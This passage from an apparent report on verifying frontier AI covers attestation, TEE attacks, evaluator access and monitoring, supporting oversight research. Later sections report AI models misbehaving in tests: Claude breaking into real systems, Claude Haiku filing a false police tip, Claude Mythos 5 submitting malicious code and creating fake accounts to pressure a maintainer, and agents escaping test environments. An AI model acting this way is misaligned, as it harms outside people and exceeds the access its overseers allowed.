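*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by researchers at Cambridge that is much like the one in the example. It is meant to let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and without the model's owner seeing the questions. Each side checks a shielded program's attestation, then sends the program encrypted files. The program decrypts them, runs the test in a closed-off area and releases a single overall score. An attestation linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test goes into a public log. Later, a second shielded program serves the model to users, but it will not start if the model's hash differs from the one in the log.

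In one experiment, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 ran on shielded Amazon servers and answered 500 prompts from each of three tests. It scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent on an ordinary AI chip. The difference came mostly from compressing the model to fit into the server's memory. On a test of toxic conversations, 2.4 per cent of its answers were toxic on the shielded servers and 2.6 per cent outside them.

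The system worked, but very slowly. Amazon's shield covered only ordinary processors, which produced fewer than two tokens (fragments of words) a second, while the AI chip produced 202. An evaluation of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of just over eight minutes. It would cost $5.80 inside the shield, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one, and 12 cents on the AI chip. Using an ordinary processor made the work about 22 times as expensive, and the shield slightly more than doubled the cost again. Based on Asad and Grunseid's figures, shielding would probably add much less on Blackwell chips, although a frontier model would need many of them.

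Outside testing would be easier to accept if both sides could keep their secrets. A company could submit an unreleased model to a government's test of bioweapons knowledge, and the government would not have to reveal its questions. But in this trial Amazon designed the hardware, signed the attestations and owned the building, and Schnabl and colleagues say that everyone involved had to trust Amazon.

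### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks that showed how much the shield depends on physical security. All three used an interposer, a small device fitted between a processor and its memory.

Battering RAM, a device built by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, cost less than 50 euros and required brief access to the inside of the server. It defeated Intel's older shield, SGX, and AMD's SEV-SNP, allowing an attacker to read and change data the shields were supposed to protect. SecurityWeek reports that the device can stay inactive to avoid detection.

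The WireTap attack, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the key that signs SGX attestations only by eavesdropping. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack takes 45 minutes with second-hand electronics. The Hacker News (2025) adds that an attacker could plant the eavesdropping device in a server while it is still in the supply chain.

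Both of those attacks worked on an older type of memory. In late October the WireTap team announced TEE.fail, which works on the current type. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment for less than $1,000 (*TEE.fail*, 2026), whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

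Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from an Intel machine that had every available security update, which let them sign false reports for any software on any processor. Without breaking Nvidia's chips, they passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran AI jobs with no protection while the checks still succeeded. They also recovered keys from a program running under AMD's newest protection. The weakness is that the processors encrypt the same data in the same memory location identically every time, so an observer can recognise repeats. Intel has indicated that it cannot correct this in existing processors with an update.

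Some attacks in 2026 needed no device. Fabricked let a malicious host read the protected memory of AMD servers and forge their attestations without opening the case, and Tom's Hardware reports that it succeeded every time. Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences recovered the root secret from AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors using only software. The attacker needs full control of the server, including its firmware, which a host has.

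A host with the root secret can calculate the signing key for every firmware version, past and future, so installing an update does not restore the inspector's confidence. Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on AMD's EPYC 7003 generation. An inspector could reasonably refuse attestations from those chips.

### "Out of scope"

Intel (2025) said its memory encryption was not designed to prevent attacks such as Battering RAM and WireTap, and that it would not list them as vulnerabilities. It said an additional integrity mode on newer processors could help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel maintained this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement and confirmed that the research extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

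AMD gave the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for planning no remedy for TEE.fail, and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for planning none for attacks like Battering RAM. Nvidia acknowledged TEE.fail after the researchers reported it in June 2025, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

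In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described another physical attack, which AMD had patched even though it considered the attack out of scope. In contrast, AMD told Shen and Qin that their attack needed no action because it relied on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) notice addressed a claim that a host could infer secrets by watching how a shielded program uses shared parts of the chip. Intel said that careful programming inside the shield could prevent this, so a reviewer of the approved program would also need to check for such programming.

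A vendor can also revoke a stolen key if it learns of the theft. After the TEE.fail team put up a public bot that made fake attestations with a genuine Intel key, Intel updated its revocation lists. It warned that anyone checking against an old copy would still accept the fakes. A host that stole a key for its own use would not announce the theft, so the key would never appear on the list.

### Why the host is the hard case

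The vendors' position makes sense for their usual customers. A bank that rents shielded computers from a large cloud company worries about hackers, other tenants and perhaps a dishonest employee. It relies on the cloud company's guards to keep outsiders from physically tampering with the machines. Chuang and colleagues advise users of these shields to make sure they trust their cloud company. An inspector cannot follow that advice, because the company guarding the machine is the one under inspection.

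Under Brotz's rule of last sole control, the host counts as the provider of every chip in its own data centre, whoever made it. The host also has unlimited time alone with the chips. Researchers who build attestation systems for AI commonly leave this problem out. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, describes a way to attest the properties of large models but excludes attacks on memory and the physical swapping of AI chips.

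If the inspector accepts reports from any genuine chip, the host could buy a separate server, extract its key in a private laboratory and use that one key to sign reports for the whole data centre. Chuang and colleagues describe a remedy in which the inspector accepts reports only from listed processors in places known to be secure. The inspector could also limit how many tokens each server's key can sign for in a day. If a server can produce at most 50 million tokens a day and its key has signed for 80 million, somebody is using the key elsewhere. With this limit, a host that stole one listed key could disguise only about one server's worth of work.

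Rezabek and colleagues try to show where a processor is. Ordinary attestation identifies the software but not where it is running, so an operator can run a certified program on a machine at home. Their system, which they tested on Google's cloud, adds a second signed report from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, and links the two reports so that both must come from the same machine. They treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, assuming that a cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its customers.

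That assumption is sensible for a start-up renting Google's machines. It is much weaker if the inspector wants to check Google's own models, or if the host is a government that can order the cloud company to cooperate. Intel suggests that owners can show which platforms they control, and thus how well they protect them, but this too helps only if the inspector trusts the owner.

Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, would extend the checks to the whole building. Tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could watch and verifiable controls on who enters would support the chips' attestations. Aarne says that much of the technology exists in pieces, but that nobody has written the precise standards an agreement would need. Such a site could give an inspector real confidence, but the inspector would also be relying on cameras, access records and rack seals,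 which would need owners too.

### The H20 dispute

Moving trust to the vendor is especially awkward when the vendor comes from a rival country. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to sell in China under American export rules. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for chips that report their location. It also said that, according to American experts, Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

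Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its head of security wrote the following week that they had no kill switches either, and that building either in would help hackers. China's regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicion, but Nvidia had no good way to disprove it. Testing cannot rule out a hidden switch, and Nvidia was very unlikely to hand over the H20's complete design. Within weeks, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

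The regulator may have had commercial motives, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Even so, a treaty that relied on attestation would give a vendor a power much like a kill switch. Washington could order an American company to revoke the certificates of chips in China, which would still work but would fail every inspection. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would worry that Washington might order the same company to certify a false key. If Chinese data centres used Huawei's chips instead, American inspectors would have to rely on a Chinese vendor.

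### American proposals to locate chips

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, the bill that alarmed Beijing, in May 2025 to stop smuggling. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of it, and the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might attach to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

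Nvidia belongs to that association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement chip tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying, "They never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the committee's text and expected the final defence bill in December. Under that text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a security mechanism for exported chips, and could choose among methods such as on-site audits and signals from the chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so the inspected party might have time to move incriminating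 items before the auditors came.

A chip can help prove its location by answering a signal quickly. A trusted computer sends a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the computer times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds must have come from no further away than:

distance ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

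A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server that queried it. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. However, someone who has stolen the chip's key can make it seem closer by answering from a computer nearer the server.

This might help show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to Beijing. But it is far too coarse to show that a server is in a guarded hall rather than a workshop across the road, which an inspector needs to know if the danger is an interposer. And because the American rule covers exports, foreign governments would learn nothing from it about data centres in the United States.

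### Could anyone find altered silicon?

An inspector who distrusts the vendor could try to examine the chips themselves, but tampering may leave little to see, as the earlier example of a change to the silicon's impurities suggests. The number of transistors in an AI chip is also a problem. If a scanner misread only one transistor in a billion, it would still produce about 200 false alarms on a chip with 200 billion transistors, and a saboteur might have changed fewer than 200.

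The inspector also needs to know what the chip should look like. Baker and colleagues list checking a chip's scanned layout against its design as an open research problem. Even if the two matched perfectly, someone would still have to review the design itself, and vendors guard their designs as closely as AI companies guard their weights.

Baker and colleagues still think security features built into AI chips could eventually give the most precise evidence about how a host uses the chips. They would like the parts that handle security to use openly published designs. But vendors would have to adopt those designs first, and hosts might have to replace insecure chips they already own. External taps could work with existing chips, which is one reason other proposals put the instrument on the cable.

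### Public logs

A chip vendor's power to certify false keys closely resembles that of the companies that issue website certificates, which browsers use to recognise genuine sites. In 2011 a hacker broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and created hundreds of false certificates. One imitated Google, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. Google and other companies later developed public logs of certificates, so that website owners can look for any they did not request. A chip vendor could log its certificates in the same way, and inspectors could compare the number of certified chips with the number the vendor had made.

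When an AI task is too demanding for an iPhone's own chip, the phone can send it to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024. Apple promised to list the measurement of every version of the service's software in a public log that it can add to but not quietly edit, and to publish the software for outside researchers to examine. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers with a logged measurement can read it. To run a version that copied people's requests, Apple would have to log that version's measurement publicly or defeat its own hardware.

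This deals with one weakness in the example of Model A, because every customer's phone makes the check, not just an inspector's. Apple also passes requests through a relay run by another company, which makes it hard to direct a particular person to a compromised server. Apple photographs the inside of each server during manufacture to guard against physical tampering, and an outside observer monitors the checks before the server goes into service. But Apple designs and certifies the chips, writes the software and runs the buildings. The log makes secret software changes much riskier, but users still have to trust Apple's hardware.

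A log needs independent readers as well. A dishonest operator could show one version to an inspector and another to everyone else. Outsiders can expose this by comparing the hash at the top of each version, which should be identical. For a treaty, each government could keep its own copy. An AI company might not want to publish its safety filters' code, since that could help people get around them, but it could log hashes of the code and let inspectors read the code in private.

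### Chips from more than one country

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. An American inspector might accept the result from an Nvidia machine and a Chinese inspector the result from a Huawei machine, if Huawei offered comparable protection. A host would have to defeat both vendors' protections to forge both results.

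The host's secrets would be less safe, because either machine could leak the model. If each platform has a 5 per cent chance of having been broken, and the two are independent, the chance that both are broken is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent

The chance that at least one is broken is:

1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent

With a third platform, these figures become about 0.01 per cent and 14.3 per cent. Each added platform makes the inspector's result more trustworthy but puts the host's weights at greater risk.

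TEE.fail is a reason to doubt the more favourable figure. The researchers could use the same kind of device on Intel and AMD processors because the two companies had chosen similar ways to encrypt memory. Two vendors in different countries could likewise share a weakness without any contact between them.

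## Who controls the instruments when frontier AI is checked today?

Attested evaluations are still at the trial stage. As of December 2026, most checks of frontier AI run as ordinary software on computers that the developer owns or rents, and only with its permission, so the developer is the host. The main examples here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The table shows who usually controls each instrument.

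| Instrument | Developer | Outside evaluator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Controls its own | Controls its own, unless a developer has bought them | Controls those its institutes write |
| Test software | Controls its own | Controls its own | Britain's institute builds its own |
| Model access | Controls it | Gets what the developer grants | Mostly the same, though the EU can demand access |
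| Usage logs | Controls them | Reads what the developer shares | Controls them on its own networks |
| Misbehaviour monitors | Controls them | Tests them by invitation | Rarely sees them |
| Compute records | Controls them, with any cloud provider | Reads them in confidence | Receives some declared totals |
| Publication rights | Can often redact | Publishes the rest | Depends on law and agreements |

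An evaluator can own an excellent test and still depend on the developer for access to the model and permission to publish the results.

### Who owns the questions?

Test questions become much less useful once the developer has the answers, because it could train a model on them. The best-known dispute about this concerns FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI presented it in November 2024 as a test that leading models almost entirely failed. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

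In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI owned the 300 FrontierMath problems it had commissioned and had most of the solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier and that it should have negotiated harder. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems, but readers who thought FrontierMath was an independent test were wrong about who owned it.

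Epoch has since published the ownership terms and kept some solutions from OpenAI. In a later set of 48 harder problems, OpenAI has 28 with their solutions, and Epoch holds back the other 20. A model that had memorised answers should do better on the 28. When Epoch tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in early 2026, the model solved 5 of the 28 (18 per cent) and 10 of the 20 (50 per cent). These results show no sign of memorisation, although the 20 may have been easier and the numbers are small.

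An evaluator has to send even a secret test question to the developer's servers before the model can answer it, so the evaluator relies on the developer's promise not to keep the question.

### How closely can an evaluator look?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers all the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model.

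Suppose a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A black-box tester may not be able to tell whether the model is capable of explaining it, unless the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse. A white-box tester could retrain a copy to stop refusing, then ask again.

Developers often grant only black-box access, along with technical information that evaluators can't verify, and allow only days for testing. Charnock and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short, shallow tests are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Deeper access is risky for the developer because an evaluator who works for several companies could carry one company's methods to another. Developers could reduce this risk by letting evaluators examine the model's internals through a controlled interface,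 without giving them the weights.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has had unusually deep access. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models in early 2026, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer.

METR has worked with Anthropic longest on its risk reports, which Anthropic publishes with some passages removed. The February 2026 report argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this argument relied on Anthropic's own test suites, monitoring and staff survey. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and judged that the survey provided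 little evidence about the overall risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Later reviews covered Anthropic's August 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) for METR, examined the danger that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

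Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for this review, published in October. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, although the reviewers made minor changes after its comments.

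### Better access, and most of the evidence redacted

The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, says the company has begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions but can still require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). A company laptop is a host-provided instrument under Brotz's rule of last sole control. The evaluator can see far more with it than from outside, but the company could also see which files the evaluator opens.

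METR published a much larger study in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

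Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a leading laboratory speeds up its research would help its competitors. But the same redactions would also hide any evidence that embarrassed Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

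### What can a reader outside verify?

The main public evidence in the November study comes from an index that combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic maintains its own version. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests.

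Anyone can run public tests on the models Anthropic sells, but outsiders can't test its unreleased models, which matter a great deal when estimating how fast AI progress is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress made one sudden jump and its rate otherwise didn't change. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

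Readers can at least see that evidence is missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence, and METR admits that the evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

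METR could also compare the public and private versions of a claim. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public August report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public wording could be accurate for 1.97 and still mislead people about how close that figure was to two.

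The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in mid-July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

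Critics doubt that any of this amounts to oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and social ties to the people it checks, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses some of those ties. Unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, METR took no payment from the company it was checking for the November study, but it used free computing from Anthropic and depends on the company for access. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that it has not become a mouthpiece, but it is harder to know how METR would respond to a threat to end its access.

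Another objection is that there may be nothing definite to audit yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while working at METR, notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike a bank auditor checking whether money is in an account, an AI evaluator often has to decide what would count as an answer. That makes it more important to publish the evidence so that others can try to interpret it. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

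### Searching the developer's logs

Usage logs record what people or programs asked a model to do and what it did. The developer normally keeps the logs of its own service and writes the software that searches them, so it decides where to look.

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a batch that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. METR's involvement helped expose the gap, even though METR controlled neither the logs nor the search.

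Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is only weak evidence that the search was thorough. If a search catches 80 per cent of incidents, the chance that it finds four out of four is:

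0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent

Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like. An outside evaluator could test the search better by planting artificial incidents in the logs without telling the people running the search. Using Claude to review Claude's behaviour is another weakness, since one version might overlook the same things as another.

In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed another gap. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, says the filters were off for 11 months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this and downgrading its February verdict, but it also ran the filters, discovered the gap and chose how to describe it.

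### How fast can a monitor stop anything?

In July 2026, during Anthropic's own evaluations or internal use, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little harm. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, both from October 2026.

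OpenAI has focused on responding quickly. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited internet access, and it now runs frontier training without live internet access.

The 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay:

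total delay = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

A faster halt makes almost no difference if nobody notices the problem for weeks. OpenAI both runs the system and reported its speed, so an outsider would need to take part in an unannounced drill to check the figure.

METR has red-teamed both companies' internal agent monitors by trying to get bad behaviour past them. This is a much better test than reading a description of a monitor, but it covers the monitor only as it was at the time, and the developer can change the settings afterwards.

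### When a government builds the test

Britain's AI Security Institute controls more of the equipment. It writes its own scenarios, builds the simulated computer networks and observes what the model does in them. The developer supplies the model and may agree to switch off its safeguards so the institute can see what the model can do without them.

In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of these tests. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Because the institute controlled the scenario, it could run it again with one detail changed, which someone reading a developer's account of an incident cannot do. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce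 the rate of attacks.

Government control does not guarantee safe or accurate equipment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the British institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, test environments built by an outside partner gave Claude access by mistake, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation. The institute made a setup error in its own test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which gave both models extra access at the start. Both compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The institute published the results on 1 December and disclosed the error in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, so readers can allow for it.

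Even when the institute controls the test environment, it does not control what the developer does with the model afterwards or whether customers receive the same model.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

In OpenAI's own test, o3 scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, but that score did not describe the product OpenAI later sold. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10 per cent. The released o3 was a different version of the model, OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test, and the two tests used different selections of problems.

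That same month, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. The version people could download was ranked later and came 32nd.

Neither case required secretly swapping the model during a test. A developer can test a model honestly in March, change its training or instructions in April, and keep citing the March result. A customer who sees the same model name on the website has little way to notice the change.

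For models with public weights, outsiders can compare a hosted service with a genuine copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to both many times and compared the distributions of answers. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published. Some services may have compressed the model to save money. The test does not work as well for Claude or GPT-6, because outsiders have no trusted copy for comparison.

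In other methods, the provider sends a measurement from inside the model along with the answer. If the inspector requests the measurement only after the answer, a dishonest provider can serve customers with a cheaper model and run the advertised one just for the inspector. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, tries to prevent this by making the provider commit to the measurement first.

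As the model answers, a separate program called a sparse autoencoder translates activity in one of the model's layers into a list of features, roughly the patterns active at each word. The provider keeps the 32 strongest features at each position, combines them all into a single hash, and sends the hash with the answer. After receiving the hash, the inspector chooses positions at random. The provider must reveal the features at those positions, and the inspector compares them with 96 reference measurements from the genuine model.

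Liu tested this on three small open models of 1.7 billion to 9 billion parameters. The method detected all 17 imitations, while the same imitations passed an older check that requested its measurement after the answer. It added at most 2.1 per cent to the running time when the provider handled 32 requests together. It raised no false alarms in 112 honest trials, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 2.6 per cent, which would mean 26 false alarms a day at 1,000 daily checks.

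The biggest weakness of Liu's method is that a provider can run the genuine model in the background to produce the right features while giving the customer an answer from another model. Liu found that this took about 97 per cent as much time as honest service, so a provider would save very little money by cheating. A host that wanted to hide a banned model would probably accept the expense, so the method is much more convincing as consumer protection than as treaty verification. Full cryptographic proofs avoid this problem but take 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as running the model normally.

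### A right to look

Governments are acquiring legal powers over some of these instruments. Most of these powers are rights of access, which let a government demand information or use of a model. To control an instrument, a government would have to decide what it records and have those records in a form the developer could not alter.

The EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information about a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model when those are not enough to judge whether the provider is obeying the law, or when it wants to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code.

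The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). These penalties give providers a strong incentive to grant access. But if the Commission's experts use an interface on the provider's servers, they have the same identity problem as everyone else.

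The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues criticize the code for not specifying what that means in practice. They try to define it with their three levels of access, including white-box access for models whose abilities have increased sharply.

It is also uncertain how far the law applies inside a developer's own laboratory. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest over models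 that no customer has used yet.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030. California can punish a developer for a false report, but SB 53 gives it no instrument of its own to detect one. A misdirected police tip would probably not count as a critical safety incident.

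New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an office to oversee developers. It too relies mainly on what developers declare.

Laws that rely on compute records have a similar weakness. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's threshold is 10²⁶. The developer normally calculates the total, and if it trains on its own chips, there may be no cloud provider's records to check that figure against.

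Anthropic says that it and other companies have signed a White House accord that commits them to working with independent auditors or evaluators. But each company still has a large say in who they are and what they can examine.

### Who can watch a model on a military network?

When a government runs an AI model on its own network, it becomes the host, and the developer may see very little. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over what the government could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

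On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

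Anthropic told the California court in March that it could not access Claude once a contractor had installed it on a closed government network. It said it had no kill switch there, could not push an update without approval, and could not see what users typed. If so, Anthropic could not interfere with an operation or find out whether the military was respecting the company's conditions.

A closed network does not remove the developer's earlier influence. Anthropic's training determines what Claude refuses to do, and the military would have trouble finding a backdoor hidden among the model's billions of parameters. The next version would also come from Anthropic. A government can worry about depending on the company without believing that it has planted anything.

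OpenAI described a different arrangement when it announced its own Pentagon agreement in February 2026. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operated and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. OpenAI would then have a monitor on the government's side, which could help it notice a forbidden use but would also give it the continuing influence that troubled the court in Anthropic's case.

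The two aims are hard to reconcile. A vendor that can observe and stop the model can help enforce limits, but the military then has to trust the vendor in a crisis. Sole control lets the military keep its operations secret from the vendor, but it also leaves the military with the only usage logs. Inspectors general and congressional committees may be able to demand those logs, but they would need to know what to ask for and have reason to think the records were complete.

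Civilian law gives outsiders little help. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California places reporting duties on the developer, which cannot report events it has no way to observe. The American and Chinese presidents' November agreement on military AI concerns these networks. At present, each government would check its own compliance using its own logs.

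## How could an inspector's monitor work in a rival's data centre?

If neither government will rely on the other's logs, an inspector needs a record that the host did not write alone. The inspector could get one by fingerprinting everything that crosses the data centre's network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that would do this. Cankaya's system overview adds a way to check the fingerprinted data later without showing them to the inspector.

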